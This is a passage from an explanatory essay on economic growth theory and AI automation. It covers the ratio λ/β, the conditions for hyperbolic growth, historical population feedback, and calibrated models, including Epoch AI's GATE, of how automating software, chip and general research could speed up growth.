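where g_R is the growth rate of the number of researchers. According to Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, the central estimate that Bloom and colleagues published in 2020 is a β of 3.1 if λ is 1, which makes λ/β about 0.32. Each doubling of technology then requires 8.6 times as many researchers to keep up the same pace. Research effort has grown by 4.3% a year, so the formula gives technology growth of 1.4%. In a Solow economy with α of one third, output grows 1.5 times as fast, or 2.1%, which is close to the actual US rate.

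If the number of researchers then stopped growing, technology growth would fall from 1.4% to 0.44% after 50 years and 0.26% after 100. Economists call the model semi-endogenous because research produces the technology, but the long-run growth rate ultimately depends on population growth, which is set outside the model. In a 2022 review summarized in his annotated list *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, Jones argues that US growth has been above its long-run rate for over 50 years because people became better educated, the economy made better use of its resources, and a growing share of the world's population went into research. None of these trends can continue forever, so growth could slow markedly unless something else supplies the researchers.

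### Adding machines to research

Suppose now that machines do part of the research. Capital gets an exponent ξ, which is its part of λ. The numbers of workers and human researchers stay fixed, so they disappear into the constants:

Y ∝ A K^α

g_A ∝ A^(−β) K^ξ

People invest part of output, so assume for the moment that capital stays proportional to output. Then

K ∝ A K^α, so K^(1−α) ∝ A, and K ∝ A^(1/(1−α))

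Better technology raises output directly, and then again through the extra machines that the output pays for. Substituting this capital stock into the research equation gives

g_A ∝ A^(ξ/(1−α) − β)

Trammell and Korinek use this equation to find the condition for hyperbolic growth:

ξ/(1 − α) > β

When the inequality holds, every advance speeds up the next one. If the two sides are equal, technology grows exponentially even with a constant population. If β is larger, growth slows toward zero, and technology rises only as a power of time. For example, with ξ = 1, β = 3 and α = 1/3, technology rises as the two-thirds power of time, so each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the one before.

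The shortcut of keeping capital proportional to output doesn't work when Y = AK, because output per machine then rises with A. Capital in that economy grows at sA − δ. If technology improved at even a constant rate, capital would grow double-exponentially. The research input K^ξ would do the same and eventually outrun A^β, however small ξ was and however large β was. So technology has to accelerate. Solving the two equations without depreciation shows that A eventually rises in proportion to K^(ξ/(1+β)), and hence

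g_K ∝ K^(ξ/(1+β))

This is the equation for hyperbolic growth, and it holds for any positive ξ.

### Where today's economy stands

When machines do all the research, ξ equals λ, and the condition becomes λ/β > 1 − α. It can hold even when ideas very quickly get harder to find, as long as output depends mostly on inputs that people can reproduce.

| Economy | α | λ/β needed for hyperbolic growth | Result if λ/β is 0.32 |
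|---|---|---|---|
| Today's production | 0.33 | above 0.67 | growth slows |
| Hanson's exponents | 0.77 | above 0.23 | hyperbolic |
| Land share of 5% | 0.95 | above 0.05 | hyperbolic |
| No fixed input | 1 | any positive value | hyperbolic |

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the threshold for hyperbolic growth at an α of 0.68. Its case for hyperbolic growth therefore doesn't need constant returns to machines, the assumption that makes the AK model look fragile. Growth would still accelerate if doubling all the machines raised output by only 61%.

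The share of land and other fixed inputs would have to stay below 32%. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between land and everything else is 0.5, an initial share of 5% reaches 32% once additional machines alone have raised output about sixfold. After that, growth would slow unless researchers found ways to use less land.

### Automating research alone

Machines might learn to do research before they can run factories and farms. Trammell and Korinek model this case with production in which capital and labor are complements and technology makes workers more efficient. Output is then roughly proportional to AL, where L is the workforce, and so is the capital stock. Machines do the research, so

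g_A ∝ A^(−β) (AL)^λ = A^(λ−β) L^λ

Hyperbolic growth now requires λ/β to be above 1, and an estimate of one third is far below that. At one third, automation would still raise long-run technology growth from a third of the population growth rate to half of it.

Those figures need a small correction because Bloom and colleagues measure technology by its effect on all inputs together, not workers alone. With α of one third, the conversion multiplies λ/β by 1.5, giving 0.48. This is the same shortfall as in the table's first row, in different units.

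Even with λ/β above 1, growth would not be truly hyperbolic if technology made only workers more efficient. With σ = 0.5, a machine can produce at most about three times what it does today, however efficient workers become. At a saving rate of 20%, the economy couldn't build machines fast enough to grow by more than 15% a year.

A temporary surge could still be large. Suppose research effort jumps tenfold and stays there. With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, technology growth jumps from 1.4% to 14% a year, then falls to 2.6% after ten years, when technology is 72% better. Such a jump doesn't look far-fetched. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many researchers as the world has now. That capacity had been doubling every ten months. The surge might also last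 long enough for researchers to work out how to automate production, and then the more favorable rows of the table would apply.

### Automating part of research

Aghion and colleagues showed that if production and research are both Cobb-Douglas, hyperbolic growth doesn't require full automation of either. Trammell later found an error in their proof and supplied a correct one, and in January 2026 Jones added a more elegant proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. Under the estimates above, capital needs to account for only 16% of the research exponent λ if α = 0.95, and 62% if α = 0.8.

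Research tasks are probably complements, with σ below 1. If a drug still needs a human to run its clinical trial, a million virtual chemists won't get it to patients much sooner. When tasks are complements, the ones that still need humans eventually limit progress, and only full automation makes growth hyperbolic.

Gradual automation can still replace population growth. If machines take over a fraction m of the remaining research tasks each year, the human researchers concentrate on ever fewer tasks, and technology grows at

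g_A = (λ/β) × [g_R + m/(1 − σ)]

With σ = 0.5, automating 2.15% of the remaining tasks each year would contribute as much to growth as the 4.3% yearly rise in research effort has. Growth could then continue at its present rate with a constant number of researchers. This is much more modest than hyperbolic growth, but it is important for countries with shrinking populations.

### When would output become infinite?

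The shortcut equation also implies that technology becomes infinite after 1/(ε × g_A) years, where ε = ξ/(1 − α) − β is the equation's exponent and g_A is technology's initial growth rate. One example is an economy where machines do everything, output already grows at 10% a year, λ is 1 and β is 3.1.

| α | ε | Years to infinity if capital always keeps pace with output | Years if people have to build up the capital |
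|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.9 | 26 | 118 |
| 0.95 | 16.9 | 12 | 59 |

The dates in the third column are far too early. If capital were always worth three years of output, growth of 50% a year would require net investment of 150% of output. With a constant saving rate, capital can grow faster only after each unit of capital produces more, so capital lags behind output throughout.

To include this lag, leave out depreciation and follow both growth rates. Because g_K = sA K^(α−1), they change according to

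(dg_K/dt)/g_K = g_A − (1 − α)g_K

(dg_A/dt)/g_A = ξg_K − βg_A

On a hyperbolic path both rates rise in proportion to 1/(t* − t), where t* is the date of infinite output. Substituting this into the two equations gives, for an economy whose output now grows at g_Y,

t* = (1 + ξ + αβ)/([ξ − β(1 − α)] × g_Y)

The shortcut uses 1 in place of 1 + ξ + αβ, so its dates here are too early by a factor of four to five. But the condition for hyperbolic growth doesn't change, because t* is still positive only if ξ exceeds β(1 − α).

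With no fixed input, the formula gives 51 years if machines do all the research and 420 years if ξ is 0.1. Any positive ξ eventually leads to infinite output, but if ξ is small, the economy could look like an ordinary AK economy for generations.

The starting growth rate matters as much as these exponents, because tripling it cuts the time until each date to a third. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that growth could exceed 30% a year even without technological progress if people saved at least 20% of output and the hardware to replace a worker cost $15,000. They based the $15,000 on 2023 hardware prices and the same estimate of the brain's computing power that Binder uses, so it has the same very large uncertainty.

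### Did people once play the role of the machines?

People were once a reproducible input, because in a poor farming society more food keeps more children alive. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that this explains why world growth sped up over thousands of years. New ideas raised output, the extra output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. In the data he uses, world output first grew by more than 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, by more than 0.3% around 1400 and by more than 3% shortly after 1900.

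Michael Kremer built a model of this process in 1993. Its equations are the ones above with people in place of machines, so growth is again hyperbolic if λ/(1 − α) > β, where 1 − α is now landowners' share of income. If λ/β was also 0.32 in the past, growth would have been hyperbolic as long as landowners received less than 32% of income. This would explain the hyperbola that von Foerster fitted to world population.

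From about 1880, parents in developed countries had fewer children as they became richer. More output no longer led to more people, so the loop broke, and growth in the richest countries has been roughly constant since. According to Davidson, robots that can do any job would restore the loop, and investors could increase the number of robots much faster than parents can increase the population.

Erdil and Besiroglu find the same theory persuasive because it fits several facts. It predicts that growth would accelerate while food limited population and stop accelerating once population growth slowed in the 20th century. It also predicts that output can't for long grow much faster than population can, and about 3% a year is the most in the historical record.

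Kremer tested the idea on five regions that had been isolated from one another since the end of the last ice age. The more people a region could be expected to have in 10,000 BCE, the more advanced its technology was in 1500. The probability of the two rankings matching exactly by chance is 1 in 120. But the regions also differed in other ways. Davidson notes that Eurasia had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia, which alone might explain why Australians didn't develop farming first.

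The broader historical record is weaker evidence than it looks. Estimates of world output thousands of years ago are largely guesswork. Most economists who study very long-run growth describe a single transition around the Industrial Revolution rather than a smooth acceleration, and the ancient data are too poor to rule this out. David Roodman fitted a hyperbolic model to the whole record and found that growth during the Industrial Revolution was faster than the model predicted. Growth since 1900 has been slower than such models predict. Davidson plausibly attributes this slowdown to falling birth rates, but he acknowledges that the rate at which ideas get harder to find may have increased instead.

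The case for hyperbolic growth after automation follows from the research equation and λ/β, both of which economists can study with modern data, so it doesn't depend on settling this question. History gives another reason to believe that a loop through ideas can operate for a long time in a real economy. If AI could replace all workers, Davidson put the probability of growth above 30% a year at more than one third. Erdil and Besiroglu gave about even odds that this century would see widespread automation followed by such growth.

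### How reliable is the estimate of one third?

Erdil and colleagues reanalyzed Bloom and colleagues' data with a statistical model that allows for random ups and downs in technology. The table compares their result with two others.

| Source | λ/β | α needed if machines do all research |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Ekerdt and Wu | 0.6 | 0.4 |

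Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue that as a larger share of the population went into research, the average researcher became less able. If they are right, ideas have become harder to find partly in appearance only, because researchers' average ability fell. Trammell and Korinek point out that AI avoids this problem, because its owners can run many copies of the most capable model. The higher figure may therefore be the right one for machines.

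It would also change the conclusion about automating research alone. Capital's historical share of about one third is just below the required 0.4, but the 42% that Jones and Tonetti report for US private business is above it. On this estimate, machines that did all the research might start to accelerate growth without taking over more of production, until the supply of machines or workers limited the acceleration.

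All three figures are low enough for an economy with an α of 0.95 to pass easily. The uncertainty matters much more for partial automation than for full automation.

The bigger problem is that the data may not be enough to estimate λ and β at all. Research effort and technology in the United States have both risen fairly steadily since 1948, with a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of data provide about as much information for separating the two exponents as three independent observations would. Their own best fit is a λ of 1.33 and a β of 5.42, but the standard errors are so large that they can't reject a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort had no effect on technology.

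Few people believe that, and Erdil and colleagues don't argue for it. They conclude that anyone who trusts the estimate of one third must already have other reasons to think more research produces more technology. If so, the ratio is estimated fairly precisely, at 0.25 with a standard error of 0.056. Two standard errors either way would put the required α between about 0.64 and 0.86.

The ratio determines whether growth is hyperbolic, but the size of each exponent affects when output becomes infinite. When α is 0.95, lowering λ from 1 to 0.2 and β in proportion increases the time to infinite output in the table from 59 to 106 years. Erdil and colleagues cite an earlier review of many studies, which found that adding researchers brings strongly diminishing returns, so the later date deserves some weight.

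Imperfect measures of technology and research raise further doubts. Total factor productivity can rise without new technology when businesses waste less. The research figures cover only American spending, though American companies also use foreign ideas. And research spending in the 1950s paid for a different kind of researcher than it does today.

β may also be different for machines. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two reasons why ideas get harder to find. One is that people need ever more years of study to reach the frontier of a field, which an AI that could absorb the whole literature might avoid. The other is that researchers may have already made the easiest discoveries, in which case an AI would face the same harder ones that are left. Only the first is a reason to expect a lower β for machines.

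### Limits on running research in parallel

A λ close to zero would mean that extra researchers hardly help, perhaps because experiments have to be done one after another. A cancer researcher with a thousand laboratories still has to wait five years to see whether patients survive that long. In models of this kind, technology grows steadily even if ideas don't get harder to find, because no amount of research can push its growth rate above some maximum.

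Suppose automating research raises technological progress to its maximum rate of 2% a year. As in the earlier models with steady technological progress, output then grows at 3% a year if α is one third, at 40% a year with a land share of 5%, and double-exponentially if machines can do everything and no input is fixed. A limit on research rules out hyperbolic growth but still permits extremely fast growth once production is automated.

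Trammell and Korinek suggest that the limit may be looser for machines than for people. A research organization can add human brains only one at a time, and people communicate slowly through speech and writing. It could instead expand an AI into one larger system whose parts exchange information almost instantly. Better technology might also raise the limit by speeding up experiments. If the limit rose quickly enough with technology, growth could still accelerate without bound, but nobody knows how quickly it would rise.

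Research may also need information that comes only from using technology in the real world. A thousand virtual engineers can't learn how a new engine wears out until somebody has run it for years. In that case, useful research grows with the economy's output rather than with the number of virtual researchers. A sudden increase in computing power alone would then achieve less than the equations imply.

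Some technologies may be hard to improve however much research goes into them. Aghion and colleagues contrast computers, which have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, with power stations, whose efficiency is limited by the laws of thermodynamics. The research equation omits such differences, because it has a single A that improves everything. If essential technologies are complements, the ones that improve most slowly limit overall growth.

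### More products, or shorter-lived profits

Alwyn Young's 1998 paper *Growth without Scale Effects* offered another explanation for why more researchers haven't produced faster growth. It began a line of models in which a larger economy makes more kinds of products. Researchers spread out over these products, so the number working on each product stays the same, and each product improves at a constant rate. If automated research spread out in the same way, there would be more kinds of products, but each would improve no faster.

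These models predict that a constant number of researchers can keep improving any given product at a steady rate. But when Bloom and colleagues checked individual products and companies, they found that research productivity was falling. It fell by about 5% a year for crop yields and at a similar rate for treatments of cancer and heart disease, and it fell in more than 85% of the companies in their sample. Davidson points out a stranger implication of a more recent model by Pietro Peretto, in which new firms dilute research. If a government banned new firms, the dilution would stop and output would become infinite at a finite date.

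Creative destruction limits growth through profits. An inventor earns money from a new product only until someone invents a better one. If the product earns π a year, the interest rate is r and rivals replace it at an average rate of h times a year, the invention is worth

v = π/(r + h)

With profits of $1 million a year and an interest rate of 5%, an invention is worth $6.7 million if the next one arrives after ten years on average, $950,000 if it arrives after one year, and $83,000 if it arrives after a month. Investors stop paying for research when an invention's value, v, falls below the cost of the research. So even if machines could do unlimited research, technology could improve only as fast as investors can profit from it. Trammell and Korinek note that many models of this type treat capital as the only input to research and still don't predict explosive growth.

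Aghion and colleagues describe a case in which automation ends growth. Innovation has two stages, and machines do the first while people do the second. As the machines become infinitely fast, every invention becomes obsolete almost at once, so nobody pays people to do the second stage, and progress stops. They also give two reasons to doubt this result. If machines can also do the second stage, growth can be explosive again. And if faster machines cost money, investors will stop paying to speed them up before the profits disappear.

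Creative destruction is a strong reason to doubt that companies will do as much research as their machines allow, but only for research that has to pay for itself through temporary profits. Governments already pay for research whose results anyone may use, and a company that owned most of the research machines would lose less by replacing its own products than by letting a rival do it. If cheap automated research pushed technology growth far below what was possible, a country could gain a great deal by funding more research directly.

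## Feedback through software, chips and output: two calibrated models

Computer chips have been far easier to improve than the rest of the economy, and automated researchers run on them. Two recent models therefore separate computing from other technology. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues ask how much of the work machines must take over before growth becomes hyperbolic. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates the world economy year by year as growing computing power automates human tasks.

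### Three kinds of research that speed each other up

Software research lets AI do more with each computation. Chip research increases the number of computations a dollar buys. General research makes the whole economy more productive. Together with spending on chips, the first two determine how much machine work is available, which AI researchers call effective compute:

E = S × H × Q

S is the efficiency of software, H is computing power per dollar of chips, and Q is the dollar value of the chips people own. A rise in E puts more virtual workers into all three kinds of research and into ordinary production. Higher output then pays for more chips.

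Suppose E rises by 1% and machines do a share f of the tasks in chip research. If the tasks combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, research effort rises by f%. With λ = 1, chips can then become f/β percent better before the growing difficulty of finding ideas brings progress back to its old pace. Better chips are themselves a rise in E, so f/β measures how much of the original 1% comes back. Adding the other routes gives the condition for hyperbolic growth:

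f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/[β_A(1 − α)] + f_Y > 1

The subscripts S, H and A stand for software, chip and general research, and f_Y is the share of tasks that machines do in ordinary production. General research is divided by 1 − α because a more productive economy can also afford more ordinary capital. The last term is the extra output that machines produce, part of which buys chips. If the sum is above 1, every increase in computing power leads to a larger one. As in the one-sector model, growth is exponential if the sum is exactly 1 and slows if the sum is below 1.

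In the calibration, β is 0.2 for chips, about 1 for software and 3.1 for the whole economy, the last being Bloom and colleagues' estimate. After chips double in efficiency, 15% more research is therefore enough to keep up the pace of progress. Software needs twice as much research after each doubling. With α of one third, the feedback strengths are:

| Where machines do every task | Feedback |
|---|---|
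| Software research | 1/1 = 1 |
| Chip research | 1/0.2 = 5 |
| General research | 1/(3.1 × ⅔) = 0.48 |
| Ordinary production | 1 |

These add up to 7.48, so if machines do the same share of tasks everywhere, that share has to exceed 1/7.48, or 13%. The other thresholds follow in the same way:

| Where machines take over tasks | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|
| All sectors | 13% |
| Software and chip research only | 17% |
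| Chip research only | 20% |
| Software research only | 100%, exactly at the border |
| General research and production only | 67% |

Software research is at the border when β is 1, because better software then makes further improvements harder by exactly as much as it helps the automated researchers. The speed of software progress therefore depends only on the stock of chips. With a fixed stock, software improves exponentially. If the stock grows at a steady rate for other reasons, software progress speeds up with it and follows a double-exponential path.

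### Why so little automation is enough

Thresholds of 13% or 20% look surprisingly low, since people would still do most of the work. They come from setting σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, to 1.

Suppose machines do 20% of the tasks in chip research. In a Cobb-Douglas function, a thousandfold increase in machines quadruples research effort, and a millionfold increase multiplies it by 16. Research effort can grow without limit, even though the number of people doing the other 80% never changes. But if σ is 0.5, even unlimited machines can't raise research effort above 1.56 times what the researchers would achieve without them. The thresholds therefore don't mean that growth would take off once machines did a fifth of chip research, because weak links would probably stop it.

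Davidson and colleagues also consider complementary tasks and find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result as long as automation advances fast enough. The task models give a rough estimate of the required speed. When machines are plentiful and people can change jobs, research effort is proportional to (1/(1 − b))^(1/(1−σ)), where b is the share of tasks machines do. If 1% more effective compute reduces the share of tasks left to people by ν%, research effort rises by ν/(1 − σ) percent. This ratio replaces f in the condition, so the thresholds become minimum speeds of automation.

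The table shows what fraction of the remaining human tasks machines must take over each time effective compute rises tenfold.

| Where automation advances | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sectors | 19% | 14% | 6% |
| Software and chip research only | 24% | 17% | 7% |
| Chip research only | 28% | 21% | 9% |

The required speed of automation looks manageable at first but keeps rising. Machines have taken over 1.7% of the remaining tasks in US private business each year, by Jones and Tonetti's count. If effective compute rose tenfold every year, automation in all sectors would have to go about eight times as fast when σ is 0.5, taking over about 14% of the remaining tasks a year. On a hyperbolic path, the tenfold increases come faster and faster. Once they arrive monthly, machines have to take over 14% of the remaining tasks every month. A task that takes a fixed time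 to automate, perhaps because a regulator has to approve the machine, would eventually end the acceleration.

### How easy is it to improve software and chips?

These results depend mostly on the low value of β for chips, because chip research supplies two thirds of the total feedback. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, discuss where such values come from. They use r, the number of times a technology doubles when cumulative research on it doubles. When λ = 1, r equals 1/β.

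For software, Epoch AI estimates r at 1.4 for training image-recognition systems, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for problem solvers. These estimates count only reductions in the computing needed to get the same result. Better software also makes new abilities possible, which raises r, but researchers need scarce computing power for experiments, which lowers it. After adjusting for both, Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate r at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

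For chips, past data suggest an r of about 5, counting all inputs to research. If thinking makes up 60% of those inputs, automating only the thinking gives an r of about 3. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill then double this to 6 because cheaper chips also let people train more capable AI. They lower it to about 4 because the easiest improvements come first, and a little further in deference to experts who think current chip technology is nearing its physical limits. They still consider r comfortably above 1.

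The next table shows how the thresholds change if chips are harder to improve, keeping r at 1 for software.

| r for chips | Chip research only | Software and chip research | All sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 17% | 13% |
| 3 | 33% | 25% | 18% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 29% |

Even if chips were as hard to improve as software, automating 29% of tasks in every sector would be enough when σ is 1. Uncertainty about r therefore matters less for these thresholds than uncertainty about whether tasks are complements.

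In their note, Davidson and colleagues put the probability of accelerating progress at about 50% if only software research is automated, 75% if machines also do chip research, and 90% if robots build the chips too. These judgments are about technology only and leave out regulation and other human obstacles. Davidson and colleagues expect acceleration to end when a technology approaches its limits and r falls below 1.

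### A singularity within six years

In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, machines do all software research but only 5% of the tasks in other sectors. The equations reach a singularity, meaning infinite output, within six years.

The feedback in this case is 1 from software, 0.25 from chips and about 0.07 from general research and production, or 1.32 in total. Software alone reaches 1, the border for a singularity, and the other sectors raise the total above it. The result is much more sensitive to the returns to software than the thresholds are. If r for software were below about 0.68, which is well inside the range of 0.4 to 3.6, the total would be below 1 and there would be no singularity.

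Near the end of such a path, effective compute grows toward infinity much faster than output does. With α of one third and a constant number of people, the equations above imply that effective compute rises about 17-million-fold each time the remaining time halves. Output rises only 1.8-fold, because machines still do just 5% of the tasks in production. Almost all the increase in effective compute comes from better software, which can't improve without limit. GATE's developers guess that software could become 10,000 times as efficient as in 2025 (their explanation of the figure gives 100,000). At either limit, software would stop improving before the remaining time had halved once. The feedback left without software improvement, 0.32, is far too weak to keep growth accelerating.

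Six years is therefore better read as the time until software research reaches some limit than as a forecast of when the economy explodes. Ord also expects each round of improvement to take some minimum time, which supports this reading.

### From computing power to automated tasks in GATE

GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) includes ceilings of this kind. Chips can become at most 100,000 times as efficient as in 2025, and the same research achieves less as they approach that limit. When chips are 316 times as efficient, which is halfway on a logarithmic scale, progress is half as fast as it would be without the limit. GATE also caps total computing, based on the heat computers can release without warming the planet too much.

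The model links automation to the amount of computation used in the largest AI training run. Machines can do 10% of tasks at the start, and that share stays the same until AI passes a certain level of capability. After that, each tenfold increase in training computation automates another 15% of all tasks. Full automation requires a training run of 10^36.5 effective operations, compared with about 5 × 10^25 for the largest run at the beginning of 2025.

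AI can partly make up for a smaller training run by computing for longer when it does a task. By default, using 100,000 times as much computing on a task has the same effect as making the training run 316 times as large. The table shows how large a run the default settings then require, compared with the largest run at the start. The last column shows how much labor input could rise if there were unlimited machines for every task they can do and people moved to the other tasks.

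| Share of tasks machines can do | Training run needed (start of 2025 = 1) | Highest possible labor input (10% automated = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| just above 10% | 230 | 1 |
| 30% | 4,800 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 100,000 | 4.4 |
| 70% | 2 million | 16 |
| 100% | 200 million | no limit |

In GATE, computing power left over from training goes to running "digital workers". A digital worker needs very little computing power for the easiest task and a billion times more for the hardest. At 2025 prices, one would need about $30 of chips for a task in the middle of the range and about $1 million for the hardest task. Digital workers are therefore extremely cheap in the first tasks that machines learn. The tasks still done by humans limit output, because GATE sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, at about 0.6, which makes them complements.

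The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, objects to keeping σ constant. An AI that does routine work for experienced professionals makes them more productive, but a later version might replace or supervise them. He thinks such changes could significantly alter the model's predictions.

### How much to invest, and how fast

GATE has an imaginary planner who knows the future and divides output each year between consumption and investment to make a typical household as well off as possible. The saving rate follows from these choices and isn't one of the model's settings. The planner can invest in chips, chip research, software research or ordinary capital, and also decides how much computing power goes to training and how much to digital workers.

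The planner invests early because it foresees the value of automation. The world pays workers about $50 trillion a year, and machines that could do all their work would produce at least that much value. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, almost a quarter of world output. Major AI firms invested around $200 billion in 2024.

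What holds the planner back is the cost of expanding quickly, known as adjustment costs. A chip industry that tries to double in a year has to pay extra for scarce equipment, materials and construction. In GATE, a dollar's worth of new capital costs the following amounts on average, depending on how much people add in a year:

| New capital added in a year, as a share of the stock | Ordinary capital | Chips |
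|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.05 | $1.34 |
| 30% | $1.15 | $2.31 |
| 50% | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| 100% | $1.50 | $10 |
| 200% | $2.00 | $39 |

(These figures follow from the model's formulas. The paper says that investing 100% of the ordinary capital stock in a year loses about 70% of the money, but its formula gives 27%.)

In GATE, about 30% of chips wear out each year, so just replacing them costs more than twice their list price. When chips are being added very quickly, doubling the number added multiplies the cost by about 16. In Binder's model of industry, every new factory is delayed by a fixed time, however much its owner pays. But GATE's planner can always add chips faster by paying more, which helps explain how investing $25 trillion could make sense in the model.

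### GATE's growth path

With the default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. Nobody invested anything close to $25 trillion in 2025, so the real economy isn't on this path.

They place more trust in the relation between automation and growth. In the simulation, growth can pass 20% a year when machines can do 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when they can do between 50% and 70%. The table above suggests why growth can be so fast while people still do most tasks. Going from 10% to 30% automation can almost double the economy's labor input, so output grows very quickly if machines learn those tasks in only a few years. The same step spread over 30 years would add about two percentage points a year.

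Stronger complementarity between tasks slows growth but usually doesn't prevent the acceleration. Potlogea and Ho also tried three further obstacles together:

- The planner acts as if research were only a tenth as productive as it is, because companies can't capture all the benefits of their discoveries.
- The planner thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks.
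- Workers whose tasks machines take over never find other work.

Growth is then 12% a year when machines can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their peak in the 20th century. It still exceeds 30% around the point of full automation.

This is less of a test than it appears, because GATE assumes that machines can eventually do every task once they have enough computing power. The planner's doubts are therefore always mistaken, and the obstacles can delay full automation but not prevent it. The third obstacle is the most severe, because keeping displaced workers idle lowers the maximum labor input at 50% automation from 4.4 to about 2.5.

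The announcement of Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) gives a wider range for growth during the automation period, 2 to 20 times the historical rate of about 3% a year. It also says that, even with modest returns to research, the world could accumulate enough computing power to automate most tasks within two decades.

After full automation, GATE becomes an AK economy. Growth eventually levels off because technology outside computing never improves. Epoch AI left such improvements out partly because they would often produce hyperbolic growth, which the planner's calculation can't handle. GATE's default exponents would also produce hyperbolic growth if chips and software had no ceilings. Under full automation, 1% more output would eventually lead to about 3.3% more effective compute, which would raise output by another 3.3%.

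### The two models compared

In the network model, the date of the singularity depends on how strongly research feeds back on itself once machines do it. In GATE, growth accelerates when training runs become large enough to automate many tasks. Better software and chips make those runs affordable, but research in GATE responds only to spending, so it doesn't speed up merely because machines have learned to do it.

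The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers this a fatal flaw. In his review for Epoch AI, he argued that GATE in effect ignores AI that is better or faster than people, including AI that could change how quickly chip factories are built. Even GATE's preset scenario for very fast progress was much slower than he thought most likely. This criticism is strongest for software, which is almost entirely responsible for the network model's six-year singularity. It is weaker for chip factories, where GATE's adjustment costs are at least an attempt to describe a real obstacle.

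The two models use nearly the same evidence on chips. GATE uses Davidson's 2023 estimate of 5.2 for r, based on graphics chips from 2006 to 2022. Its developers then assume that 1% more spending buys only 0.35% more research effort, which lowers the return on spending to about 1.8 for chips and 0.44 for software. That adjustment makes sense when some of the extra money goes to higher salaries for a limited number of researchers, but less so for automated researchers, whose owners can run more copies by buying more chips.

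GATE also needs separate values for λ and β, and there is very little data for λ. It sets λ to 0.4 for human research on both chips and software, based on an estimate for the chess program Stockfish, which had by far the best data. No one knows how well this estimate applies to a chip industry with its own laboratories and factories.

Little direct evidence supports the steep adjustment costs for chips either. A survey of 635 chip-factory projects found that construction took 1.6 to 2.2 years, which supports the time scale in the formula. The developers assumed the exponent of 4, which makes very fast expansion so expensive. Golub calls the model's assumptions about adjustment costs controversial but adds that modeling has to start somewhere.

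The amount of training needed for full automation is even more uncertain. The default comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra that compared AI with the human brain and with evolution. GATE allows values from 10^33 to 10^41 operations. At the low end, with the other settings unchanged, new automation would begin with a training run about 6 times as large as the largest at the start of 2025, and full automation would require one 63,000 times as large. At the high end, these multiples would be 24,000 and 6 trillion. The developers also cite work by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph suggesting that moving data between chips could severely limit runs beyond 10^28 to 10^31 operations. Even if software became 10,000 times as efficient, the default requirement for full automation would fall within that range.

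GATE also assumes that AI can do physical work without robots, that suitable training data never run out, and that people invent no new tasks for themselves, all of which make automation look easier. It leaves out technology other than computing, which makes growth look slower. In the model's documentation, Epoch AI says that the results are conditional on the assumptions and that the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns. It also warns that the planner's calculation can fail to find the best plan, and suggests changing the settings slightly to see whether a surprising result still holds.

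The $25 trillion is perhaps the clearest sign that GATE is missing something. Making the planner underestimate research hardly changes it, and adding doubts about automation lowers AI investment only from 24% to about 15% of world output. Potlogea and Ho think the hundredfold gap with actual investment is some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they admit that investors may see errors in GATE that its developers don't. Such errors seem more likely to explain most of the gap. Real investors don't know how much computing full automation requires, would have to pay for robots as well as chips, and can't count on keeping the profits.
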